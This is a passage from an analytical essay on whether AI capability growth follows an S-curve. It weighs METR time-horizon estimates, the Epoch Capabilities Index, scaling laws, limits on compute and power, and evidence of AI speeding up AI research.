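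Perez argues that a turning point also requires governments to change how finance and large companies operate, and to spread the gains more widely. She told Lebdioui that even the European Green Deal and America's Inflation Reduction Act were "isolated patches" on an old framework. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 falls well short of that, because it has little to do with finance or inequality. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors.

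A government rescue of AI companies could be mistaken for a turning point. According to Storm, OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025 that the company might need government loan guarantees. If a government guaranteed AI companies' debts after a crash and asked for little in return, Perez would probably see a repeat of 2008, with the old owners still in charge and no broader reform.

The boom could also end without a crash. If revenue grows by the 64% a year that Warren and Gildea think necessary, customers will be paying for the new data centres by late 2028, and companies will need less speculative money. That would support the view that the information revolution is already in its deployment period.

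## Whether AI capability follows an S-curve

Companies are buying AI chips because they expect AI systems to keep improving. Sceptics expect capability to follow an S-curve, and some think it has already passed the inflection point. The answer depends heavily on how people measure capability, because some measures must flatten whatever happens to the technology.

### Why test scores flatten

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by more than 90 points in 14 months to reach 97.6%. It can rise by at most another 2.4 points, however much AI systems improve.

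Suppose an AI system has ability $a$ and a question has difficulty $b$ on the same scale. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If ability rises by the same amount every year, $P$ follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The curve flattens once $a$ is well above $b$, even though $a$ is still rising just as fast. On a test with harder questions, the curve would flatten later.

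The same gain in ability is therefore worth fewer points near the top. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported in October 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath as a whole had risen from about 10% to 25% since January. In this model, the odds of a correct answer tripled. Tripling the odds at a score of 97.6% would raise the score only to 99.2%.

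### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues at the research non-profit METR proposed a measure without this limit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The success rate still cannot exceed 100%, but the time horizon is measured in hours and has no maximum.

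Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at these numbers. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. Engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

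$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives some of METR's estimates, which come from slightly different versions of the suite.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
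| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. But METR warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

The horizon estimate for a strong system depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve because METR had too few long tasks. If $\beta$ is 0.6, an AI system with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours and 20% of tasks that take 120 hours. METR had many tasks near the shorter length but none over 30 hours.

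METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its performance. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

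METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse on tasks that needed judgement.

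### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI avoids the 100% limit by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as the formula for test scores does. When the best systems reach the top of an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the index isn't tied to any outside measure, such as human working time, so a score means little by itself.

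Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the leading score at about 126 in March 2023, 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The score rose by about 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third. The exact rates depend on when companies released their systems, but the score shows no sign of levelling off.

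A steady rise on this scale means the odds of solving any problem grow by a constant factor each year. Each benchmark in the index can therefore follow its own S-curve while the index rises in a straight line.

### Scaling laws and their inputs

Steady progress over time can hide diminishing returns to effort, as it did with Moore's law. For language models, the diminishing returns appear in scaling laws, which often have the form

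$$L=E+kC^{-a}$$

In the formula $L = E + kC^{-a}$, $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $C$ is the computing power (compute) used to train it, and $k$ sets the starting level of the avoidable error, $L - E$. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports results that imply an exponent $a$ of about 0.15. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the avoidable error, and halving it takes about 100 times as much.

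Progress has been fast because the inputs have grown even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If training compute grows as fast as the stock of chips, the combined effect is equivalent to about ten times as much compute every year, and the avoidable error falls by a steady 29% a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the error would fall by only 15% a year. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since Cunningham and colleagues note that it has depended on growing compute.

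A falling error can also have a large effect on what a system can do. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the system makes a mistake on a fraction $e$ of steps, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-e)}\approx\frac{0.69}{e}$$

An AI system that makes mistakes on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, that length is 138 steps, and at 0.25% it is 277. Accuracy rises by only half a percentage point and then a quarter of a point, but the task length doubles each time. Sinha and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. By the same reasoning, a real ceiling could arise if something kept the error rate above 0.1%. The system would then have less than a 50% chance of completing tasks longer than about 693 steps, unless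 it learned to correct its own mistakes.

Money is the easiest limit to estimate. The four largest builders of data centres plan to spend $730 billion in 2026. If their spending grew by 80% a year, it would reach $7.7 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Spending therefore can't keep growing at that rate for long, although cheaper chips would let compute grow faster than spending.

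Electricity supply grows more slowly than chip orders. If chips do 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year, increasing compute 3.3-fold a year takes about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. That is about 13 times as much after three years, and power companies rarely add capacity that fast.

Data are harder to assess, because companies can change the kind they use. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can attempt problems, a computer can check the answers, and the results can become training data. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this training had brought large gains in 2025, mostly without larger training runs. It works less well for tasks such as choosing a research topic, where nobody can check the answer quickly.

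These limits are good reasons to expect the inputs to grow more slowly at some point, but they don't show when. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR added that it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

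### An S-curve through METR's data

The Wharton curve, first in Scott Alexander's list of premature S-curves, comes from a February 2026 paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

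They also proposed an explanation. In their view, early progress came from making base models larger and training them on more data. That progress slowed, but from late 2024 companies trained models to reason step by step before answering, which started a second wave. For a reasoning model released on date $d$, the horizon is

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr]$$

where $b$ is base capability, $r$ is reasoning capability, and the two constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their weights. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. Both $b$ and $r$ follow logistic curves. Ge and colleagues estimated that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026.

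Multiplying the two parts makes sense, since reasoning is of little use to a model that knows nothing. Multiplication can also make a series of S-curves look exponential. If three components each grow by 10% a year, their product grows by about 33%. The product's growth falls to 21% when one component levels off, to 10% when a second does, and to zero when the third does. Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this for logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Their proof implies that percentage growth will fall in stages, but in METR's data it appears to have sped up after 2024. The curve Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up when reasoning begins, but their proof does not cover that case.

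The table gives the mean squared error of each curve against METR's horizons, but Ge and colleagues do not state the units. If the horizons are in minutes, the simple S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

| Curve | What the fitting method tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | Horizons | 27.37 |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 203.69 |
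| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 511.80 |
| Base and reasoning exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,874.67 |

The comparison in the last column favours the simple S-curve, because it was the only curve fitted to minimise that error. The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. A curve that combines a base and a reasoning exponential can reproduce METR's single exponential if the weight on reasoning is close to zero, so it should fit at least as well, but its error is more than eight times as large.

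Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They warn that the comparison is unfair because the curves come from different methods, that their own curves have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They say more evidence is needed that base and reasoning capability multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say a plateau deserves equal consideration. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated goal in the abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

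### Minutes or logarithms

METR had also tried a logistic curve, but according to Ge and colleagues, its inflection point lay far in the future. The choice of error measure can greatly change the result. Suppose a forecaster compares two curves for three AI systems with horizons of 4, 30 and 110 minutes.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 4-minute system | 1 | 5 |
| Prediction for the 30-minute system | 32 | 27 |
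| Prediction for the 110-minute system | 112 | 125 |
| Mean squared error in minutes | 5.7 | 78 |
| Mean squared error in natural logarithms | 0.64 | 0.026 |

Curve A fits 14 times better when error is measured in minutes, and curve B fits 25 times better when it is measured in logarithms. For the weakest system, curve A predicts only a quarter of the true figure, but it is off by only three minutes. As with user counts, the last few readings dominate a fit that does not use logarithms, and an S-curve can match them well if the strongest systems lie near a straight line.

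Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. Thomas Kwa, who helped design the measure, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the error bars had usually been a factor of about two in each direction. An estimate of 110 minutes could therefore mean anything from 55 to 220 minutes, so coming within 5 minutes of it is only weak evidence for a curve. But fitting logarithms gives GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, as much weight as the newest system. A forecaster who thinks reasoning models changed the trend could reasonably fit logarithms to recent systems alone.

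### What the next AI systems showed

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their simple curve, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The nearest figures are about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and, according to Bengio and colleagues, just over two hours for the best system in August. If the curve was at about two hours on 6 June, its ceiling was about four hours.

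Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of almost 12 hours in February 2026, three times that level. The comparison is not exact, because METR had changed its task suite in January. But the new suite raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes (METR 2026), which is far too little to explain the gap. Excluding public tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, still well above the ceiling. The bottom of METR's confidence interval is also well above it.

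METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, published before Ge and colleagues' paper, was already above four hours. The estimate's confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it would not have ruled out the curve by itself, but the two results together do.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes gives less than five hours by February 2026, while doubling every four months gives nearly ten. Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence for faster growth as well as evidence against a plateau.

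The curve that combined base and reasoning capability remained plausible for longer because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Under this curve, reasoning would reach half its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and could at most double after that. Base capability was already past its inflection point, so the horizon could not rise much more than twofold. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach that limit by early October. METR's finding in November that progress on some tasks was still exponential therefore counts against this curve too, although the new suite makes a direct comparison difficult.

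AI capability could still follow an S-curve with a higher ceiling, because early growth does not show where a curve will level off, just as early user numbers could not show which of two products would reach a million. Ge and colleagues' claim that progress will stop without new breakthroughs also remains possible, since they say their data cannot predict whether one will come. This makes their explanation hard to refute, because they could attribute any further growth to the start of another S-curve.

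### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss tested the shape of the trend more directly in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026). He estimated the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together, instead of calculating horizons first and then fitting a trend to them. He then tried four different paths for ability over time. All four fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

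| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages with wide ranges. For the linear path, the 95% range for one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029. Moss warns that even these ranges are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact.

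Kwa replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early years badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data, and the four paths still predicted the results about equally well. This result supports Ge and colleagues' point that the data alone cannot rule out a plateau. But it supports faster-than-exponential growth just as much, so it gives no reason to favour the S-curve.

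Moss also argued that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones reduce the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. METR staff disputed this, and a statistician working with METR got longer 80% horizons with a similar method. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor would not change how fast the horizons grow, and Moss estimates that his correction would delay his forecasts by little more than a year.

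### An uneven scale

A doubling of the time horizon may represent different gains in capability at different horizon lengths. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

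An uneven scale can produce bends in a curve even when ability improves at a constant rate. As an exaggerated example, suppose that each doubling of an AI system's horizon takes one unit of ability, except that a single unit is also enough to go from 2 minutes to 30. A system that gains one unit every six months would go from 1 minute to 2, then to 30, then to 60. Its horizon would seem to leap ahead and then slow down sharply.

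Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their direct estimates of ability, suitably rescaled, rise almost exactly as METR's plot does. But they warn that there may be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than about a day. A run of unusually difficult tasks could then produce the first sign of a plateau, and a run of easy ones could produce a sudden acceleration.

Progress also differs between kinds of work. Kwa reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. In METR's November update, AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

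Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI to test extrapolations of METR's trend. It finds that the 80% horizon on real internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The data are useful because they come from real work, but they cover only four months at one company. Researchers may also give better systems harder tasks, which would keep the success rate down even as the systems improved. The slow growth is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, but it is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to every office job.

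### AI that speeds up AI research

A logistic curve assumes that the ceiling stays where it is. If AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, the ceiling may rise as capability does. Suppose that capability $N$ starts at 1 and follows the logistic equation, but with a ceiling of

$$K=100N^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly capability raises its own ceiling. With $\varepsilon=0$, the ceiling is fixed at 100. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, capability catches up with its ceiling at 10,000. With $\varepsilon=1$, the ceiling is always 100 times the current level, so growth is exponential and never levels off. Weak feedback thus raises the top of the S-curve, and strong enough feedback removes it.

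Cunningham and colleagues study this feedback, often called recursive self-improvement, with a model from the economics of innovation. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Against this, each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or compute only if

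$$R\times S\times T>1$$

$R$ is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. $S$ is how much effective research effort rises as AI capability increases, and $T$ is how much capability rises as algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the feedback between AI capability and AI research to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, based partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

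Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. If outside inputs alone would make algorithms improve at a rate $g_0$, and the feedback has a fraction $x$ of the strength it needs, the long-run rate is

$$g=g_0+xg=\frac{g_0}{1-x}$$

With $x=9/15=0.6$, progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. But if staff and compute stopped growing, $g_0$ would be zero and progress would gradually slow. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, progress would still have no fixed ceiling, so it would not follow a logistic curve even in this case.

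METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that the feedback is already having an effect. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and a narrower estimate of 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) from Anthropic's own capability index. METR thought AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, and that hiring or a single breakthrough could not explain why the acceleration had lasted.

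The results include three unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a steady rate with one jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. But METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. A doubling also doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining, because in the calculation above, feedback at 60% of the threshold more than doubles the rate.

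Several things could end the acceleration. Suppose the cost of training an AI model comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even reducing its cost to zero cuts the total by only 50%. Progress would surge and then stop until AI, or people, could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also note that some algorithms are already close to a limit, since a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency.

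*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model in which rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying growth. In the model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be fast without self-amplifying feedback. Improvements that spread between companies can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. A forecaster who watches only the capability curve could therefore miss both the start of a self-amplifying period and its approaching end.

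Better forecasts would need data that AI companies mostly don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, but the public report omits most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster.
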